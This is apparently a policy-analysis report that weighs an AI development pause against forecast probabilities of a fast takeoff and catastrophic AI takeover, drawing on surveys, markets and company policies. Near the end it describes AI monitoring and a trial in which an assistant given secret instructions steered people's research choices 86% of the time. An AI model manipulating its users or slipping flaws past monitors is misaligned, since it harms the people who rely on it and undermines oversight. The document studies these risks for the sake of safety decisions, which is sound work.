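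If H is the total hazard over a whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511. Gan's fit requires each month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause then leaves about 36% of the 1.386, or 0.493, and running existing models during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

The pause therefore averts 35 percentage points of risk. With the size of the catastrophe (V) at 100 years of world output and c at 0.05, the threshold is

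p* = 0.05 / (0.35 × 100) = 0.14%

The reference thresholds assume that a pause averts only 2 points. The other combinations of c and V give thresholds of 0.03%, 0.29% and 1.4%, each about one-seventeenth of the corresponding reference threshold.

The result depends on what companies do with their computing power during the pause. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety, which is normally 5%. The table applies these assumptions to three versions of the pause, with total computing power held constant as in Gan's fit.

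| Use of computing power during a 12-month pause | Speed of safety learning | Risk after the pause | Threshold (c = 0.05, V = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual | 57% | 0.28% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Usual | 40% | 0.14% |
| Research computing power moves to safety | 2.2 times the usual | 15% | 0.08% |

The project's simplest pause sends all computing power to customers, so the first row fits it best. That row also shows what the ordinary pause would achieve if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk from 75% to 76%, because the existing models would be in use for another year.

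The 75% is much higher than most estimates. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5% to 10%. Those figures don't assume a fast takeoff, so they are probably too low to use as q, the chance that a takeoff ends in catastrophe. The next table keeps Gan's figure for the effect of a year's ordinary safety research and changes only the risk at full speed.

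| Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause | Threshold (c = 0.05, V = 100) | Threshold (c = 0.05, V = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 8% | 79% |

A V of 100, roughly the loss from human extinction, may be too high here because the project counts any irreversible AI takeover as a catastrophe. The group notes that people could say a takeover has happened once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once more than a billion people have died. If a billion people died, an eighth of the world's population, the loss would be about 12.5 years of output, which gives a threshold of about 1.1% at the project's level of risk.

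### Whether to pause now or later

Gan's pause begins when the Automated Coder arrives, but a pause in 2026 would probably come before then. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good once that milestone is close. Some of its members think strict limits today would clearly help on average, while others think the effect would be neutral or weakly good.

A pause before the Automated Coder milestone mostly delays that milestone and does less to lengthen the takeoff that follows. It would also use up time that the United States may need later. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If the United States used that year in 2026, it might not have it in 2028, and c, the fixed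 cost of a pause, does not include this loss.

Waiting is also risky, because officials could change their minds, or might not agree that the Automated Coder had arrived until companies had gone well beyond it. A pause now would also give companies time to secure their models against theft, which might preserve more of the lead than racing would. If a pause today averted 3.5 percentage points of risk, a tenth of Gan's figure, the threshold would be 1.4%, still below the 5% to 10% yearly chance that Lifland's forecasts imply.

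A rival that keeps going could cancel much of the benefit of a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower races, a risk cap or a lag on research models lowers the leader's risk but raises the world's total. Both measures slow the leader late in the takeoff, when a follower that catches up would have very capable systems. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

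An agreement binding both countries would avoid this but would become harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or about 25 months if both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much each country gains from cooperating.

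In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that making a superintelligent system safe would probably take more than a year. His group's preferred plan is an agreement between the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. He gives this plan a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe, and the group puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5% to 20%.

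### Probabilities from AI company staff

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to a May 2026 article in The Decoder.

Clark's forecast is for the full automation of AI research, which would not necessarily speed up progress. Companies would still have to wait for experiments and training runs. If waiting took up half the time between models, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of progress, too little for an intelligence explosion. New ideas could also become harder to find as quickly as AI got better at finding them, as they do with the AI Futures Project's median settings.

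Clark's 60% therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that a fast takeoff follows. Multiplying by Lifland's 30% for superintelligence within a year and 60% within three years gives 18% and 36%. These may be too low, because Lifland's period starts with automated coding, and Clark's event would come later, when less progress is needed to reach superintelligence. AI researchers gave a median of 10% for superintelligence within two years of human-level machines, which would give 6%. Even 6% is far above the 0.14% threshold, but it is below the highest two thresholds in the previous table for people who put the risk at 5% or 1%.

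In September 2026, Clark and more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI research. The others included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, according to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. People who accept that date can still disagree about what would follow. In the METR pilot, both groups gave a threefold acceleration only about a one-in-five chance even if AI outperformed people at month-long projects.

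AI company staff can see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders can't. They also have a financial interest in their companies' success, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to want to work there. The AI Futures Project treats their forecasts as weak evidence. Some company researchers it respects expect automated AI research even sooner than it does, but many others expect it later. It argues that if nobody at the companies thought the Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do should count as weak evidence for it.

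More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatures show that concern is widespread among staff, but not how likely they think a takeoff is.

### Critics and replies

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to the AI Futures Project's method. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, and changing the one that controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has 8 parameters and still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

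The AI Futures Project accepted that task length is a weak guide and has since added the uplift and revenue methods. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from the similar dates all three methods gave. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams.

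The group's dates have also moved a lot. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, mostly because the group had corrected how it modelled AI's effect on research. By April, new evidence had led the group to move the dates about a year and a half earlier. Given the group's estimate of risk, errors of this size would not change the decision about pausing. If Lifland's median were 2040, the same calculation would give a yearly chance of 1.5% to 3% that a fast takeoff begins, still at least ten times the 0.14% threshold.

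Ramez Naam, a technology writer, questions whether an intelligence explosion is under way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were getting much better at research, these scores should be rising.

In the AI Futures Project's model, progress stays close to an exponential trend until shortly before the Automated Coder arrives, so steady progress in 2026 fits both the group's forecast and Naam's doubts. Flat scores on research tasks are harder to reconcile with the forecast, because it also depends on research taste improving. On this point, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. Those results were unpublished in August, and they cover only tasks whose answers people can check, which leaves out much of what makes research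 difficult.

The uplift forecast is a better test. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, uplift should rise from 2 in August 2026 to about 3.3 six months later and 6.3 after a year. A controlled trial that still found engineers working only slightly faster with AI would be strong evidence against his date. METR's earlier study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

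Naam's criticism concerns p, the probability of a takeoff, but others dispute q. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the group's plan for an American–Chinese pause because they reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. The group's argument does not require inevitability, since a q of 10% still gives a threshold of 0.8% when V is 100. A critic who put q at 1% would get a threshold of about 8%, within the 5% to 10% a year that Lifland's forecasts imply.

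## What a probability above the threshold shows

All 20 published probabilities in the table below, which are for a fast takeoff or something close to one, exceed 0.5%, the lowest reference threshold for a pause. Of these, 17 also exceed 2.5%, 15 exceed 5% and three exceed 25%. But most of them cover several years, and the threshold for a one-year pause should be compared with the probability over about one year. Converted to yearly rates, nine are above 5% and none is clearly above 25%.

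| Event | Time window | Group | Credence | Highest threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines beat people at every task, and the explosion argument is right | Machines by 2027 | AI researchers, 2023 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same machines, then a dramatic speed-up within two years | Machines by 2027 | AI researchers, 2023 | 2% | 0.5% |
| The same machines, then superintelligence within two years | Machines by 2027 | AI researchers, 2023 | 1% | 0.5% |
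| AI progress three times faster | August 2025 to end of 2028 | METR's experts | 20% | 5% |
| AI progress three times faster | August 2025 to end of 2028 | METR's superforecasters | 8% | 5% |
| Rapid scenario | End of 2030 | Economists | at most 14% | 5% |
| Rapid scenario | End of 2030 | Superforecasters | at most 12.6% | 5% |
| Rapid scenario | End of 2030 | American public | at most 18.1% | 5% |
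| AGI exists | 2022 to 2030 | Tournament experts | at most 9% | 5% |
| AGI exists | 2022 to 2030 | Tournament superforecasters | at most 1% | 0.5% |
| Weak AGI, then superintelligence within two years | AGI by September 2027 | Metaculus | 23% | 5% |
| General AI, then superintelligence within two years | AI by November 2030 | Metaculus | 23% | 5% |
| World output doubles in one year without a slower doubling first | By 2050 | Metaculus | 18% | 5% |
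| Fast take-off | Before 2030 | Manifold | 20% | 5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Before 2035 | Manifold | 78% | 25% |
| Software intelligence explosion | Before 2040 | Manifold | 66% | 25% |
| Takeoff lasting up to one year begins | An average year | Lifland | 5% | 2.5% |
| Takeoff lasting up to three years begins | An average year | Lifland | 10% | 5% |
| AI builds its successor, then superintelligence within one year | Successor by end of 2028 | Clark and Lifland, combined | 18% | 5% |
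| AI builds its successor, then superintelligence within three years | Successor by end of 2028 | Clark and Lifland, combined | 36% | 25% |

Figures marked "at most" are for events broader than a takeoff, so they can exceed a threshold even if the probability of a takeoff does not. Several figures are products of two forecasts, and Lifland's 5% is 4.8% before rounding. The table uses medians where surveys published only medians. It does not correct for forecasters' past errors or for the chance that they already expected a pause.

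### Matching the time windows

If the chance of a takeoff is the same every year, a probability P over T years equals 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) a year. METR's experts gave 20% for the 3.4 years from August 2025 to the end of 2028, or about 6% a year. The superforecasters gave 8%, or about 2.4% a year. The experts' yearly figure still exceeds the 5% threshold, while the superforecasters' is just below 2.5%.

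The next table converts all 20 credences in this way. Where a forecast combines the arrival of AGI with what follows, the window ends at the arrival date. The last two columns reverse the cost–loss calculation to give the smallest conditional probability of catastrophe (q) that would justify a pause costing 5% of a year's output and averting a fifth of the expected loss.

| Credence per year | Source | Highest threshold exceeded | Smallest q if V = 100 | Smallest q if V = 10 |
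|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Metaculus, weak AGI | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 16% | Clark and Lifland, three-year takeoff | 5% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 15% | Manifold, explosion before 2035 | 5% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 10% | Lifland, three-year takeoff | 5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 7% | Clark and Lifland, one-year takeoff; Manifold, software explosion | 5% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 6% | METR's experts; Metaculus, general AI; Manifold, take-off before 2030 | 5% | 4% | 40% |
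| 5% | Lifland, one-year takeoff | 2.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 4% | Public, rapid scenario | 2.5% | 6% | 63% |
| 3% | Economists and superforecasters, rapid scenario | 2.5% | 8% | 83% |
| 2.4% | METR's superforecasters | 0.5% | 10% | none |
| 1.1% to 1.2% | AI researchers, explosion argument; tournament experts | 0.5% | 22% | none |
| 0.8% | Metaculus, world output | 0.5% | 31% | none |
| 0.5% | AI researchers, speed-up | none | 50% | none |
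| 0.25% | AI researchers, superintelligence | none | 100% | none |
| 0.13% | Tournament superforecasters | none | none | none |

The assumption of a constant rate is crude, and 6% is probably too low for 2026 and 2027. The two-year period in METR's question has to end before 2029, so an acceleration of exactly threefold would have to begin by January 2027. A later start would require a sharper acceleration, such as a year at the ordinary pace followed by a year at five times that pace. Much of the experts' 20% therefore covers accelerations that begin in 2026 or 2027.

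A yearly figure also excludes the benefit of a pause for later takeoffs, when its safety research would still be useful. METR's superforecasters put about 5.6 of their 8 percentage points after the first year. If the pause averted only 0.4% of the expected loss from those later takeoffs, their forecast would reach the 2.5% threshold. If it averted 5%, that would be equivalent to raising their yearly probability from 2.4% to 3.8%. The gap between 2.4% and 2.5% is therefore too small to settle whether to pause.

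### Which disputes could change the answer

A person's yearly credence in a takeoff is also the break-even ratio of a pause's cost to the loss it would avert if a takeoff came. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 6% should favour a pause that costs less than 6% of that loss.

For that person, a dispute about cost matters only if the catastrophe would be fairly small. With q at 10% and V at 100, the pause averts 2 years of output and is worthwhile if it costs less than 12% of a year's output. That limit is about three times what the United States lost in responding to Covid-19, and more than twice the higher reference cost. With V at 10, the limit falls to 1.2%, which is within the plausible range of costs, so a better cost estimate could settle whether the pause is worthwhile.

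At 2.4% a year, the limits on cost are 4.8% and 0.48%. The first is close to the top of the plausible range of costs, and the second is below the whole range. METR's superforecasters should therefore favour a cheap pause and reject an expensive one if they think a takeoff has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If they think it would at worst kill one person in ten, they should reject both.

The forgone benefit (b) can also reverse the decision. With a 6% chance of takeoff, V at 100 and the higher reference cost, the pause remains worthwhile until b exceeds about 1.2 years of world output. With V at 10 and the lower cost, the limit is about 12 days of output. People who expect extinction can therefore favour a pause even if they think it would forgo large gains in growth and medicine, but very small forgone gains would be enough to reverse the decision for people who expect smaller catastrophes.

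### A threshold that is always exceeded

A critic could reply that a test which gives the same answer every year is useless for deciding when to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter attracted over 30,000 signatories (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). AI researchers' forecasts that year exceeded the 0.5% threshold, but governments did not impose a pause, and no takeoff followed in the next three years.

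The absence of a takeoff is weak evidence against the rule, because at 1.1% a year the chance of no takeoff in three years was about 97%. Fruit growers who protect their crops at a 3% threshold also expect most of their precautions to be unnecessary.

The answer has also changed over time. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave at most 0.13% a year, below all four thresholds. METR's superforecasters gave 2.4% in 2025. The two groups forecast different events, but a twentyfold rise is hard to attribute to wording alone.

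But the critic is right about timing. The rule compares pausing now with never pausing, and governments can also pause later. Suppose they can pause only once, because a second year's delay would let a rival overtake them. The chance of takeoff this year is 6%, and a pause costs 0.05 years of output but averts a loss of 2 years of output if a takeoff is coming. Pausing now gains 0.06 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.07 years of output on average. Waiting a year gains 2 × p − 0.05, where p is next year's probability of takeoff, but only if no takeoff begins this year, which has a 94% chance. Waiting is therefore better if p is above about 6.2%.

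Almost any expected rise in the probability is then a reason to save the pause for later, even though 6% is more than twice the 2.5% threshold. This assumes that governments will still be able to pause later. If there is only an even chance that they could agree on a pause a year later, waiting is better only if the probability will be above about 10% by then. If they could pause every year, they would have no reason to wait, and should pause in each year that the probability exceeds the threshold.

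### Groups too far apart to average

Combining METR's forecasts of acceleration with its forecasts of harm widens the gap between experts and superforecasters. If we again use each group's median for extreme societal events as q (18% for experts, 0.5% for superforecasters), the annual probability of a takeoff that ends in catastrophe is about 1.1% from the experts' forecasts and 0.012% from the superforecasters', a 90-fold difference.

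The four thresholds for this combined probability are 0.05%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 2.5%. How many of them a combined forecast exceeds depends on how one averages the two groups' forecasts.

| Method | Result | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each group's figures, then take the ordinary average | 0.55% | 3 |
| Average each figure across the groups, then multiply | 0.39% | 2 |
| Multiply each group's figures, then take the geometric mean | 0.11% | 1 |

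The cost–loss rule supports the first method, which gives the average expected loss. But that method weights the two groups equally, and the rule doesn't justify equal weights. A decision-maker can instead calculate how much weight the experts would need for a pause to be worthwhile.

| Cost of the pause (c) | Size of the catastrophe (V) | Weight on the experts at which a pause pays |
|---|---|---|
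| 0.01 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 10 | no weight is enough |

Someone who thinks the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts gives the experts a weight of 25%, and should favour a pause if V is 100. A weight is easier to argue about than a single average, because people can say whether they would trust the experts that much. But at the lowest cost, a group needs only a 4% weight to decide the matter, so any sufficiently alarmed group could do so unless the decision-maker has a reason to give it less.

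The probability depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a discussion at Harvard, using a question on extinction and similar disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also changed the question slightly. Asking only leading researchers does not remove the disagreement, since *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the 25 interviewed were divided too.

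Events can shift the weights given to different forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a machine-verified solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the solution took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours.

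If mathematicians accept the solution, someone who gave the two camps equal weight should raise the optimistic camp's weight to about 73%, because 0.81/(0.81 + 0.30) = 0.73. The solution would be evidence about how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence about q, on which METR's groups disagree most.

### When the threshold is as uncertain as the credence

Although the threshold depends on guesses about q and the effectiveness of a pause (e), comparing probabilities with it is still useful, because uncertainty about the threshold often favours a pause. With the lower cost and V at 100, the experts' threshold is about 0.3% and the superforecasters' is 10%. The average of the two is about 5%, but the correct calculation averages the loss, not the threshold. This means using the average q, about 9%, which gives a threshold of 0.54%, roughly a tenth as high. A person who isn't sure which group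 is right should therefore support a pause at a much lower probability than the midpoint of the two thresholds.

Errors in the credence and the threshold may also be related. In METR's pilot, the experts gave higher figures for both, so the product of the averages (0.39%) is lower than the average of the products (0.55%). The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two figures rise together.

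The relationship between p and e could also be negative. If a takeoff is likely because many companies know how to start one, a pause would be hard to enforce. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 20% and e is 5%, and an even chance that p is 2% and e is 35%. The averages are 11% and 20%, and their product is 2.2%. But the average of the products is only 0.85%, because the pause is most effective when a takeoff is least likely. With q at 10% and V at 10, the pause is worth 0.85% of a year's output, but multiplying the averages gives 2.2%. That error would make a pause costing 1% of a year's output look worthwhile when it is not.

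Nobody has asked forecasters for p, q and e together, so the size and even the direction of the second relationship are unknown. A survey that collected all three from each respondent could measure both.

### Whether a pause would hold

The cost–loss rule treats the decision-maker like a grower, whose heaters work when lit. A government or company that announces a pause depends on what others do. Let h be the chance that a pause holds, and d the share by which a failed pause would raise the expected loss. The average effectiveness is then

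h × e − (1 − h) × d

If e is 20%, h is 50% and d is 5%, it falls from 20% to 7.5%, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. If h is instead 20%, the two terms cancel and no probability justifies the pause.

Anthropic gives a reason to think that d is above zero. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would be less able to study safety. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training at a certain capability threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced that pledge with more flexible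 responses in February 2026.

Countries face a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a loss of control is worth −C, and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. In a simplified version of the model, a state that races alone is certain to win if nothing goes wrong, the loser gets nothing, and each state has an even chance of winning if both pause. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, and a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. A state should therefore keep to a joint pause if losing control is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

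If some of the benefits spread and the loser still gets 0.3, the figure falls to about 1.3. In both cases, a state that pauses alone gives up its chance of winning and still faces the risk from its rival, so two states may keep racing even though both would prefer a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust problem. Their 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

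Verification would help, but it has to be cheap and quick. In Gan's model of an agreement between a leading country and a rival six months behind, cooperation is impossible from the start if monitoring costs twice as much, and possible for almost 32 months if it costs half as much. A rival with as much computing power as the leader could catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, which leaves much less time to discover cheating.

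When a pause might not hold, the rule still gives a ceiling on what enforcement is worth. At a 6% chance of takeoff, a pause that holds gains 0.07 years of world output, net of its cost. Governments should therefore be willing to spend up to 7% of a year's world output to turn a pause that would certainly fail into one that would certainly hold. Inspecting data centres would probably cost far less.

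### Triggers based on measured acceleration

Most AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise particular safeguards. AI companies do not decide when to act by comparing a forecast with a probability threshold. Anthropic's policy has a capability threshold for automated research, which is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

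Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as progress at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, double the rate means 81-fold growth a year. The threefold acceleration in METR's pilot would mean 729-fold growth, so Anthropic's trigger is much easier to reach than the event the forecasters considered.

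By November 2026, Anthropic was close to this trigger or past it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, although METR had warned in May that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate.

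Whether 1.9 counts as double is partly a matter of interpretation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's documents for its planned share offering said only that it might soon do so. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

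A trigger of this kind has an advantage over a forecast, because people with very different expectations can agree in advance on what to measure. But it also has a built-in delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That gap of nearly four months would be about a third of a year-long takeoff.

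METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A trigger can thus be reached while the danger is small, because it measures the speed of progress, which is relevant to p but gives little evidence about q. To measure something relevant to q, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in the work of AI systems and counting how many get past both Anthropic's automated monitors and its staff. The monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50. In one trial, people making research decisions used an AI assistant with secret instructions to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time, so human approval alone may provide little protection.

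Other measurements could show whether an acceleration will continue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Clark and Pachocki co-wrote, uses r, the returns to research effort. The feedback loop can sustain itself only if r is above 1. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this speedup. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require companies to report the figures needed to estimate r, but they give neither a probability of an explosion nor a level of r at which to act.

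### Limits on acceptable risk

Nuclear and aviation regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable. AI companies seldom do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they mostly use capability thresholds instead of a stated limit, or compare a new model's risk with a baseline that varies by company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its terms, such as "acceptable" risk, were vague. It recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that limits should include a margin of safety, because risk estimates are uncertain.

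The cost–loss rule can supply such a number. With the higher reference cost and V at 100, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a takeoff that ends in catastrophe exceeds 0.25% a year, or about 0.02% a month. With V at 10, the threshold is about 0.2% a month. The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month for each company is about 50 times the first monthly threshold and five times the second. The difference roughly measures how much extra risk the group would accept to avoid losing to China.

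### What a credence adds to a trigger

A trigger should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. Whether it does depends on its likelihood ratio. Suppose the pace of progress would double before 60% of takeoffs that begin within a year, and in 10% of years that no takeoff follows. The ratio is then 6.

| Credence before | If progress has doubled | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
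| 6% (METR's experts) | 28% | 2.8% |
| 2.4% (METR's superforecasters) | 13% | 1.1% |
| 0.13% (tournament superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.06% |

For METR's superforecasters, the doubling would justify a pause at the 2.5% and 5% thresholds, which their forecast did not exceed before. For the experts, the doubling would raise the probability above even the 25% threshold, and without it the probability would fall below 5%. The tournament superforecasters' probability would exceed only the lowest threshold, so they would need a more reliable trigger to exceed the others.

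The 60% and 10% are illustrative, because there has never been a takeoff to test them against. They also assume that the doubling was a surprise, so forecasters who already expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic in 2026 should move less. But nearly all the credences in the tables predate METR's November 2026 findings, and some forecasters have since revised theirs. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which suggests that the 5% and 10% a year derived from Lifland's April forecast are now too low.
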